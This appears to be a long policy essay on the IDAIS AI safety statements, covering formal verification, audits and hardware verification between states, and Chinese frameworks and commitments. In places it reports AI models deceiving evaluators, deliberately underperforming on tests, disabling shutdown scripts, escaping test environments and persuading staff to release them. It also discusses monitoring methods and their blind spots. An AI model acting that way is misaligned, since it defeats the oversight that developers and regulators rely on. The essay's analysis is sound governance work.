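The agent writes a program, a specification, and enough of a proof for an automatic checker to confirm that the program meets the specification. In *Re:Form* (2025), Yan, Che and colleagues, including Zhou Bowen and the Shanghai signatory Fu Jie, trained language models to do this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Even a model with 500 million parameters learned to write code that passed the verifier. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) credits the laboratory with breakthroughs in key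 formal verification technologies. The article is promotional, and it also makes a more specific and modest claim, that the laboratory had applied the methods to software verification for the first time.

The resulting guarantee is strong but covers only what the specification requires. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Such gaps matter more when an AI system writes both the code and the specification, because a careless or dishonest system can choose a requirement that is easy to satisfy.

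People use the vocabulary of design loosely, as with the laboratory's reasoning model, SafeWork-R1. Its developers say that safety-oriented reinforcement learning gives it "intrinsic safety reasoning", but they apply this during post-training, after the model has learned from its main training data. By the IDAIS organisers' definition, that looks more like adding safety later. It may well make the model behave better, but it provides no guarantee, so the developers have to test whether it does.

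### Whether anyone can specify the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that the threats people fear most involve physical and social systems too complicated to model accurately. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. For example, to prove that a chatbot's answer will not help someone make a pathogen, a developer would need to know what that person already knows, who else they might ask, and which laboratory steps will work.

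Scientists who favour guarantees accept much of this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference that April, divides building trustworthy systems into specification, design and verification. According to The Decoder, it warns that even simple errors in specifying human goals can lead to deception or power-seeking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, keeps this division. It gives specification about one page and design about seven, although specification is arguably where a guarantee is most likely to fail.

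The usual reply is that developers can prove narrower claims. For example, an engineer could try to prove that a DNA-synthesis machine's software refuses every sequence on a list, even though developers may not be able to show that an AI system will never help with a biological attack. An engineer could also try to prove that a program running in an isolated environment cannot write to files outside it. Dong's suggestion to check model-written code by proof is similarly narrow.

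These bounds would cover some of the Beijing red lines much better than others. Proofs about isolation could make self-replication much harder, and proofs about other software could remove many of the flaws that cyberattacks exploit. Proofs would do little about power-seeking or deception, which nobody has adequately defined in formal terms. Several narrow guarantees also don't necessarily add up to a broad one. If a system has a one in a billion chance of escaping through a software flaw but a one in a thousand chance of persuading an employee to let it out, the overall risk of escape is still about one in a thousand.

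Still, proving the narrow claims rules out particular routes to disaster and shows where risk remains. The objection therefore gives grounds to doubt that anyone can prove a general-purpose system safe as a whole, at least with present knowledge, but it's a poor reason not to prove the parts that can be specified.

### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, a more practical objection was the amount of labor required. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described in *seL4* (2009). It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a million-line program would need around 2,300 person-years, so engineers reserved full verification for small and critical components.

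During 2026 the effort needed for verification fell sharply, as AI systems became able to write long machine-checked proofs in days or less. If verification took a hundredth of the effort it took for seL4, the million-line program would require 23 person-years, which a large company could easily staff. Developers could also repeat the proof after each update.

Faster proofs help supporters of guarantees most where the specification is already clear, as with operating systems, encryption software and the boundaries of an isolated environment. They also help engineers improve specifications. If a proof takes an hour rather than months, an engineer can soon see which absurd programs satisfy a badly worded requirement, correct it and try again.

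Sceptics can reply that proof was never the main obstacle. Mathematicians give a proof-writing system an exact statement to prove, but nobody has an exact statement of "does no serious harm". If proving accounted for half the work of a safety guarantee, and writing the world model and specification for the other half, eliminating the work of proving would only halve the total. Proving is probably a much smaller share of the work for a general-purpose system. In the grid example, easier proof reduces ε but leaves δ unchanged. It also doesn't help much with the weights of a language model, which contain no readable instructions for a specification to refer to.

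AI systems could also draft the world models and specifications, which is probably the best hope of making broader guarantees practical. However, a proof checker can only establish that a proof is valid, not that the specification captures what people wanted. If the system that drafts it might be deceptive, people have to review the draft themselves or find another system they have better reason to trust. For a model of a whole hospital or financial market, that review could easily take more effort than any other part of the work.

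## Audits, verification and research funding

A regulator who receives a safety case still has to check whether it is true. The developer might have left out a bad result, tested a different model from the one it releases, or switched off a safeguard after approval. The signatories in Oxford therefore asked for independent audits of frontier developers, covering both information security and model safety. According to CHAI's copy of the statement, they also wanted developers to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. This second request, which doesn't appear in the Beijing or Venice texts, is useful because an auditor can check predictions against results without knowing how the model works. If the predictions keep failing, the developer doesn't understand its model well enough to guarantee much about it.

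### From the auditor to the market

The Venice signatories wanted auditors to have enough access to a developer's "staff, systems and records" to verify its claims. An auditor could then learn from the records which tests the developer ran, repeat them on the systems, and ask staff about anything that wasn't written down. Such access would have helped the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, who couldn't establish whether the company had used the case to make a decision.

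*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded levels of assurance for such audits and discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay. Those risks are probably worse in AI than in accounting, because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor who loses a client for being strict can't easily replace it. Rival companies could check each other instead. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults, but a test of public models leaves out everything a company uses only internally.

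The audit results would go to a domestic authority, and other countries would accept that authority's decision. The Venice statement calls this mutual recognition. It also proposes an international body to bring the national authorities together, set standards and, over time, help enforce them, for example by making market access conditional on compliance. The earlier Beijing statement is more definite about market access, which would depend on an international audit of whether a country's regulations meet the global standard. The international auditors would therefore inspect governments, which would be responsible for inspecting the models.

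Aviation already works roughly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. Regulators also rely heavily on each other's certification of aircraft, which saves a lot of duplicated work but also spreads the mistakes of whichever regulator the others trust most. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and other regulators largely accepted the result. Two crashes then killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

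Market access provides less leverage in AI than in aviation. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so exclusion from the Chinese market would cost them little. A company that uses a model only for its own research doesn't need a market for it, and anyone can download an open-weight model from another country. Restricting access would work best in large markets that foreign developers already depend on.

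The closest existing equivalent to the proposed international body is a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists the United States as a member of the network, but not China. The network develops evaluation methods, which are useful groundwork for mutual recognition, but it doesn't audit regulations.

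### Checking a developer in another country

Mutual recognition is difficult between governments that expect each other to cheat. The Venice signatories hoped researchers would develop ways for a state to check a foreign developer's evaluation results and, eventually, another state's declarations of large training runs. In the IDAIS text, they name independent audits, software audit trails and hardware mechanisms on chips, and want the methods to preserve privacy. The table adds confidential evaluation, the main way to test a model without exposing it.

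| Method | What goes in | What a successful check proves | What a developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Records, interviews, access to the model | The developer's account matches what the auditors saw | Anything outside the auditors' access |
| Software audit trail | A log of fingerprints of data, code and results | The logged computation happened as recorded | Computation that nobody logged |
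| Hardware mechanism | Measurements from chips, power supplies or cables | How much computing took place and, in ambitious designs, what kind | Undeclared chips, or a flaw planted in the device |
| Confidential evaluation | A private model, a private test and code both sides have reviewed | This code produced this score from these inputs | Abilities that the model did not use in the test |

Audits are the only one of these methods in regular use, but they are the hardest to extend to a rival state, because an inspector with access to a model's weights might steal them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's main study of the subject, concludes that countries could arrange inspections by people fairly quickly but shouldn't make an agreement depend on them alone.

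Software audit trails rely on *hashes*. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data gives a different string. A developer who has handed over a hash can't substitute other data later without changing the hash. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training into blocks and records hashes for each one. To check a block, a client runs it again inside a secure enclave and compares the results. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The comparison allows a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

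Because the client can check blocks separately, it can check just a sample. Like spot checks on an AI system's work, sampling is good at showing that most of a training run was as declared, but much worse at finding a short stretch of extra training that changed the model's behaviour. If one block in 10,000 is falsified, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. The protocol is also a research design, intended for customers of a commercial provider, who face a less determined opponent than a government would.

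The main choice for hardware is whether to build the mechanism into the chip or attach it outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that functions on the chip could leave the smallest margins of error, whereas some outside devices could work with chips that are already installed. Harack and colleagues favour outside devices for new mechanisms. A new function on the chip would probably need the help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and take several years to spread. A rival government also couldn't inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so it would have to worry about hidden functions. Existing chip features help only a little so far. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the secure enclaves on Nvidia's chips were, as of April 2026, better suited to limited checks on a single processor than to certifying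 a whole frontier training run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most concrete outside device, a tap on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre that would hash all the traffic. An auditor could later pick any stretch of traffic and demand the original data, which would go to a sealed facility for checking. Optical splitters would copy the light in a fibre without any electronics, so the two sides wouldn't have to trust the same processor. The design also removes hidden signals, such as a message encoded in the timing of data packets. It can't detect data carried out on a hard drive, so the building would still need guards and cameras. The researchers had not yet built a demonstration device, which they expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

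Confidential evaluation would let a developer prove a test result without showing anyone the model. Lawfare explains that one side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. For high-stakes tests, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer first hands over a hash of the model it actually uses, which then shows that the same model arrived for testing. The examiner can also keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

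According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), recent chips already allow some tests of this kind, but probably not securely enough to withstand every state-level attack. Even perfect security would not stop a model from deliberately doing badly on a test run in a neutral data centre.

Researchers disagree widely about how soon verification could work between states. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries couldn't yet verify rules about computation in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. Their judgement is more convincing because it assumes that developers can split training across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. The experts consulted for the UN brief, including Russell and Trager, gave estimates for hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

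The Safe AI Forum's latest work, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), divides the options into verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. Its authors, who include Chinese and Western researchers, write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Two years after the Venice statement, a government that wanted to check a foreign developer's safety case would therefore still have to rely mainly on people and documents.

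### Verified safeguards and safe systems

If these methods all worked, a state could confirm that a developer ran the tests it reported and installed the safeguards it described, but this wouldn't by itself show that the system is safe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects outsiders to be able to verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer used, where its data came from and whether it followed its declared safety procedures. But current techniques can't reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model, and many of a model's properties are hard for even its developer to verify.

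Verifying the facts in a safety case can raise a regulator's confidence only up to a limit. Suppose the regulator is 75% sure that the facts are true, and 80% sure that the system is safe if they are. If false facts count as no evidence of safety, the case supports 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% confidence. Perfect verification would raise this to 80%, and raising it further would require a better argument from the facts to the system's safety.

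An outside auditor might well have found the recent eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. But an auditor could confirm all of the company's test results for Claude Opus 4.6 and still share METR's doubt about whether the model could hide dangerous goals.

Research on verification has concentrated on computing power, which is the easier problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers many agreements verifiable with enough political will, but it leaves to future work how to design a regime ensuring that developers train frontier models only under a safety case. Such a regime would be close to the Venice statement's central demand.

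Verification is still useful for rules about what developers do, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a delay before release, because states can check compliance directly. The remaining arguments about such rules are mostly over where to set the limit, and Dong thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics from that decision.

### What nuclear inspectors could count

The Beijing signatories cited the Cold War cooperation that helped avert nuclear war as a precedent. The Venice signatories didn't mention nuclear weapons, but wrote that trusted verification methods had let states commit to international agreements despite geopolitical tension, and could do so again. The history of nuclear arms control supports this. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles.

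Inspectors under that treaty could count missiles. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them, and American inspectors stayed outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check what came out. Because one permitted missile resembled a banned one, they used an imaging machine to look inside the canisters. Inspectors of civilian nuclear plants can measure uranium enrichment, which is typically between 3% and 5% for power reactors and around 90% for weapons-grade uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no such physical trace to distinguish a forbidden computation from a permitted one.

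They could still do some accounting. Nuclear inspectors calculate the material a plant can't account for:

*unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The same can be done with computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs used 6.5 million, inspectors would want to account for the other 700,000. Power meters could help to show whether chips were idle during those hours, but not what any busy chips were doing.

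The comparison also gets worse with time, because the uranium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed by physics, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Nuclear inspectors work with a threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If the computing power needed for an AI capability halved every year, then after five years 700,000 chip-hours would do work that once took 22.4 million, about three times the data centre's whole monthly capacity. A gap that was harmless when inspectors agreed to tolerate it could become dangerous without anyone breaking a rule. Unlike a destroyed missile, a deleted model may also survive in a copy the developer kept.

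One response is to control AI hardware more strictly. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require operators to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify well enough, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. Because inspectors can count idle chips, this would make verification more like nuclear inspection. But it would also give up a large part of the technology's use, and the IDAIS signatories wanted to preserve broad access to its benefits.

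A more basic mismatch is that the signatories want to combine the technical judgement of a reactor regulator with the intrusive checks of an arms-control treaty, and there is no example in nuclear history of states doing both at once. Arms-control inspectors check whether a country has kept within agreed limits, and don't have to decide whether a missile is safe. Domestic regulators judge whether reactors are safe, which is the nuclear counterpart of assessing a safety case, but international oversight of their work is fairly weak. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments write reports and comment on each other's.

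### The demand for a third

The signatories knew that much of the science was missing, and in Oxford they called for funding to develop it. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others had called for the same share a week earlier, in a paper that *Science* later published as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). The Beijing signatories repeated the figure for developers and government funders.

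The Venice statement instead called for the money to go into global funds for independent research, with contributions from states, philanthropists, companies and experts. In the version Gardels printed, these funds should eventually reach "a third" of AI R&D. In AGORA's copy, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending. AGORA reproduces the official text, so its wording is probably the later one, which would mean the number was removed.

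There was a decent reason for the change, since a company that spends a third of its budget on safety keeps control of the money and the results, whereas an independent fund on that scale would work more like a very large tax. But the new wording is almost impossible to breach, because almost any share could be called significant. The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement includes no spending target at all.

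Actual safety spending is hard to establish because companies usually report R&D as a single figure. *Managing extreme AI risks* estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Publications are a poor guide to budgets, especially when companies keep much of their research private, but safety's share of spending would have to be at least ten times its share of publications to come close to the original target.

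Public programmes are small by comparison. ARIA gave its work on quantitative guarantees £59 million over several years. The Singapore AI Safety Institute expected worldwide AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, or several hundred billion dollars, most of it for data centres. If only a tenth of $500 billion went to R&D, a third of that R&D spending would be almost $17 billion a year. ARIA's whole programme would be less than 0.5% of that amount.

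A spending rule would also need its own auditors. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the cost as safety research. Counting staff can also give a different result from counting spending. A developer that spends 80% of its R&D budget on computing and 20% on staff could assign half its researchers to safety and still spend only 10% of the budget on it, unless those researchers also got a share of the computing. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent systems, over four years. It dissolved the team doing that research the following May, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise while it was in force.

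Singapore's 2026 conference on research priorities had a more modest aim, to drive investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with advances in capability. Read as a funding rule, this would keep the ratio of safety to capability funding roughly where it is. If safety receives 2% of the money now, its share could stay at 2% indefinitely without falling short of the aim.

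## Influence on the Chinese government and Chinese companies

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech as one of several signs that China wants to cooperate on AI. Three months after the speech, the Oxford signatories asked governments to help keep emergency shutdowns possible, so their statement could not have prompted his remark.

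### Telling influence from coincidence

Four kinds of evidence could suggest that an IDAIS statement influenced a Chinese document. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. The document cites the statement.
2. It repeats distinctive wording from the statement.
3. Signatories helped to draft it.
4. It came out after the statement.

The strength of each piece of evidence depends on how likely it would be without any influence. Suppose an observer is 20% confident that a statement influenced a document, and then finds a phrase in the document that is ten times as likely to appear if the statement influenced it as if it didn't. The observer should now be about 71% confident. Learning only that the document came out after the statement should barely change the 20%, because Chinese agencies publish documents on AI every few months anyway.

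Similar wording does not always show that one text influenced another, because both may draw on the same earlier ideas. At the end of February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published basic safety requirements for generative AI. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. These requirements cover every red line in the Beijing statement except power seeking, but TC260 published them ten days before the scientists met in Beijing.

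Ideas can also travel from China to the dialogues. The Venice signatories called AI safety a "global public good". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet and has signed several IDAIS statements, had already led the drafting of a paper by Chinese institutions that described it the same way. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, date the paper to July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting.

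Xue's career also shows why a signatory's part in drafting is ambiguous evidence of influence. In 2021 a government advisory body that he chaired published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. If he recommends this to officials now, he may be repeating a view he held long before the first dialogue.

The lack of a citation, however, is weak evidence that the dialogues had no influence. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers to keep confidential who said what, partly so that a good proposal doesn't become controversial because of where it came from. A successful dialogue may therefore leave little evidence of its influence, which makes claims of influence hard to prove or refute.

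### How expert dialogues are meant to work

Heide went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, so this guide is a fair account of what the organisers hoped for. Guest and colleagues expected most of the influence to be private, with participants talking to their own institutions back home. A public statement would also help by showing that experts in both countries are worried. Each side might otherwise neglect safety because it assumes the other will.

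The model for the dialogues is the Pugwash conferences, which Gardels credits with helping to achieve the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. In 1967, for example, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still said that missile defences would save lives. Scientists from both sides argued at Pugwash and similar meetings that such defences would drive an arms race, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the missile treaty, which limited them.

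That was 15 years after the first Pugwash conference, and IDAIS is only three years old. It's too early to call the dialogues a failure for lack of a treaty, although AI may develop too quickly to wait 15 years for one. Pugwash also had trouble being heard. Its early funder, Cyrus Eaton, had a reputation in the United States for sympathy with communism, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks.

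One objection to such dialogues is that organisers select people who will agree. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting participants who want to solve the problem and are willing to look beyond official positions. This probably improves the conversations, but it also makes agreement among the participants poor evidence that Chinese and Western experts in general agree. At least eight of the 14 members of the steering committee that the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists for its 2026 research agenda had also signed an IDAIS statement, so the agenda and the statements are not independent evidence of a consensus.

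Critics also doubt that the experts can speak for those in power. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American ones, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. These ties give participants more access to officials but less freedom to disagree with them. But access doesn't guarantee influence. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, many academic debates about AI governance seem to have little effect on Chinese policymaking.

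### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), came out shortly before the Venice statement, so only the Oxford and Beijing statements could have influenced it. It warns that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

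Power seeking was the one Beijing red line missing from TC260's February document. Its appearance in a later TC260 document, six months after the Beijing meeting, is mild evidence of influence. But the same sentence also warns that AI might become self-aware, which isn't on the Beijing list, and fears of machines seizing power are much older than either text. TC260 classed these dangers as ethical risks, alongside changing attitudes to work and having children. Its technical measures for ethical risks deal with discrimination and with emergency controls in important sectors, and none is specific to self-replication.

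The framework comes closer to the Beijing statement where it proposes registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. But the United States and the European Union had already adopted thresholds based on computing power, so TC260 could have copied those instead. The framework also advises developers to test their systems regularly and write detailed reports, but it doesn't specify who would judge the reports or who could stop a release because of them.

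Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2025. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that the government drafted it with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. Version 2.0 added principles for grading risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains, and a principle on preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models.

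China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calling the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. The laboratory had co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue two months earlier. This suggests a possible link, but Wang's comment on the framework doesn't show that anyone from the dialogue helped write it.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes closest to the scientists' warnings. It warns that models may take resources without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did badly after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less trustworthy, which was also the Shanghai signatories' concern. It also calls for research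 into common norms for catastrophic risks.

However, TC260 attributes these cases to reports from the industry. AI companies had published several such incidents by September 2026, so Chinese officials could have learned of the problem without IDAIS. The framework's call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response evidently follows the party leadership. Xi Jinping had listed the same four things in July, and the last three appeared in the official summary of a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that drafted the framework, and both belong to the internet regulator.

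The framework also makes innovation its first priority and recommends supervised "sandboxes", where developers can make and correct mistakes. This differs sharply from the Oxford and Beijing statements, under which a developer has to show that a system is safe before anyone may use it. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one official describes combining company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Another admits that routine specialist testing of models' safeguards is still lacking.

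The framework is voluntary. But regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its recommendations could therefore matter more in practice than that status suggests.

### A Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The best evidence of influence comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues studied its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They describe the founders, including Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, as "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea for years and act when a political opening appears.

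Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a conference in Beijing the following June, several Chinese experts were enthusiastic about China having one too. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders made it a goal to establish a system for supervising AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. In the end, a network of existing institutions took on the role, so the government did not have to choose among the competing groups.

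At the launch, the founders presented an initiative that asks scientists and governments to work towards "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Five months earlier, the Venice signatories had written that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines", and then proposed early-warning thresholds. The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. The two texts use the same unusual phrases in the same order, and Yao and Xue were involved in both. The initiative also opens with a reference to "various consensuses formed within the scientific community", which is close to a citation, though it doesn't name IDAIS.

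The Chinese text is weaker than the English because it calls for early warning of AI systems that may bring catastrophe but leaves out the word "thresholds". A foreign reader would therefore expect a defined level of capability that requires action, while a Chinese official would find only a call for vigilance. Neither version requires a developer to prove anything. The association's English name also puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

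It's also unclear how much the association can do with these ideas. According to Concordia AI, a government planning official confirmed in July 2025 that it had state support. But when Singer and colleagues wrote their study that June, the association didn't test models, though some of its members did, and it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions. If so, the signatories most clearly succeeded in shaping how China presents itself abroad, and had much less effect on what it requires of developers at home.

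The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, shows less sign of influence. It proposes shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The Venice signatories had also wanted mutual recognition, but trade officials have used that term for decades. The Shanghai dialogue ended only the day before the plan's release, too late for its statement to have much effect on the plan. Concordia AI notes that the plan came out in the conference's name and that no government body has publicly taken responsibility for implementing it.

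### What Chinese companies promised

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models before releasing or updating them, and set "realistic" baselines for risk. Singer and colleagues treat these commitments as a domestic version of the ones companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which makes Seoul a more likely source for them than IDAIS. The Chinese commitments are looser than the Seoul ones, because a company can choose its baseline without specifying what it will do if a model exceeds it.

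The CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a revised version of the 2024 text, came out at the World AI Conference the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. It says less about loss of control than the 2024 text did, whereas one would expect it to say more if the dialogue had influenced it. The 2024 text promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and the 2025 framework replaced this with a promise to assess the risk of people abusing AI in high-risk settings. Two experts from CAICT, the state-affiliated think tank that led the work on the framework, signed the Shanghai statement the same week, so having signatories at the responsible institution is evidently not enough to get an idea into a document.

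The revision also added a promise to take part in international dialogue on safety. By then, five more companies had joined. CAICT's website lists 43 ways companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to show what any particular company does. In its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT wrote that AI safety was becoming harder to test and that the industry urgently needed an overall framework for action.

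Zhipu offers the strongest evidence of a link between signing a statement and a company's conduct. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit. Zhang may already have been more worried than other executives, which would explain both signatures. The Seoul commitments committed Zhipu to publishing a frontier safety policy, but METR's December 2025 list of companies that had published one included no Chinese companies.

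The table compares these texts, and Xi's July 2026 speech, with the main demands of the IDAIS statements.

| Text | Burden of proof on developers | Thresholds | Safety case | Approval before release on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | No, only advice to test and report | Registration above an unspecified level of capacity | No | No |
| Frameworks 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | None with legal force | Grades of risk | Not in officials' accounts | None with legal force |
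| Company commitments (2024, 2025) | No, only a promise to test | Baselines set by each company | No | No |
| CnAISDA initiative (2025) | No | Early-warning thresholds, in English only | No | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | No | No | No | No |
| Xi's speech (2026) | Only a general call for laws | An early-warning system without stated levels | No | No |

### What Chinese leaders mean by control

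On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws and warning systems to keep AI under human control at all times. MIRI sees this as a sign that China is willing to coordinate on the most serious risks. The speech carries weight because officials and companies study speeches by leaders of Xi's rank for guidance.

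Short comments by China specialists in Stanford's DigiChina *Forum* give some support to this view. Rebecca Arcesati writes that the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu points out that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches on AI, whereas Xi gave it prominence.

But Arcesati doubts that Xi means the same thing by "control" as AI safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech seemed to use it even more broadly, to include preserving human judgement.

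The difference would matter if a regulator had to choose between a model that never produces a politically forbidden sentence but deceives its testers and one that is honest with its testers but sometimes criticises the party. An IDAIS signatory would worry much more about the first, while an official who mainly wanted political control would block the second.

Some evidence for a technical meaning appeared two months later in TC260's third framework. Arcesati had seen a possible clue in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks". The framework's inherent risks include models that deceive evaluators, and its secondary risks include AI escaping human control. It therefore describes the danger much as the IDAIS signatories do. This doesn't prove that Xi sees it the same way, because version 2.0 of the framework had already covered secondary risks and his speechwriters may have borrowed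 the regulator's headings.

There is even less evidence that the signatories persuaded the leadership. Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing Chinese leaders, and cite the Politburo's April 2025 meeting on AI. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, was the expert who briefed that meeting. According to Concordia AI, he first spoke publicly about frontier safety that July, when he warned that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. He may have read the IDAIS statements, but he didn't speak publicly for the dialogues. The phrase "always under human control" had also been in Xue's ethical norms since 2021.

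MIRI's memo mixes the views of officials and scientists, so it doesn't settle the question. Five of its 12 items concern CnAISDA or individual academics, including the IDAIS signatories Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi. Their opinions show that prominent Chinese scientists are worried, but not that the government agrees with them. The official statements in the memo support cooperation in general terms, and none requires a developer to prove that a system is safe.

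Lu suggests that the tone also changed because Chinese models are approaching the frontier, and a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to show that it takes other countries' concerns seriously. She leaves open whether action will follow.

### Rules with legal force

Chinese law has changed less than the speeches have. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, but doesn't specify what developers of frontier models have to show. That month, TC260 circulated a draft guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). The guide, drafted by people from hospital statistics, education, transport, banking and technology companies, covers applications rather than frontier risk.

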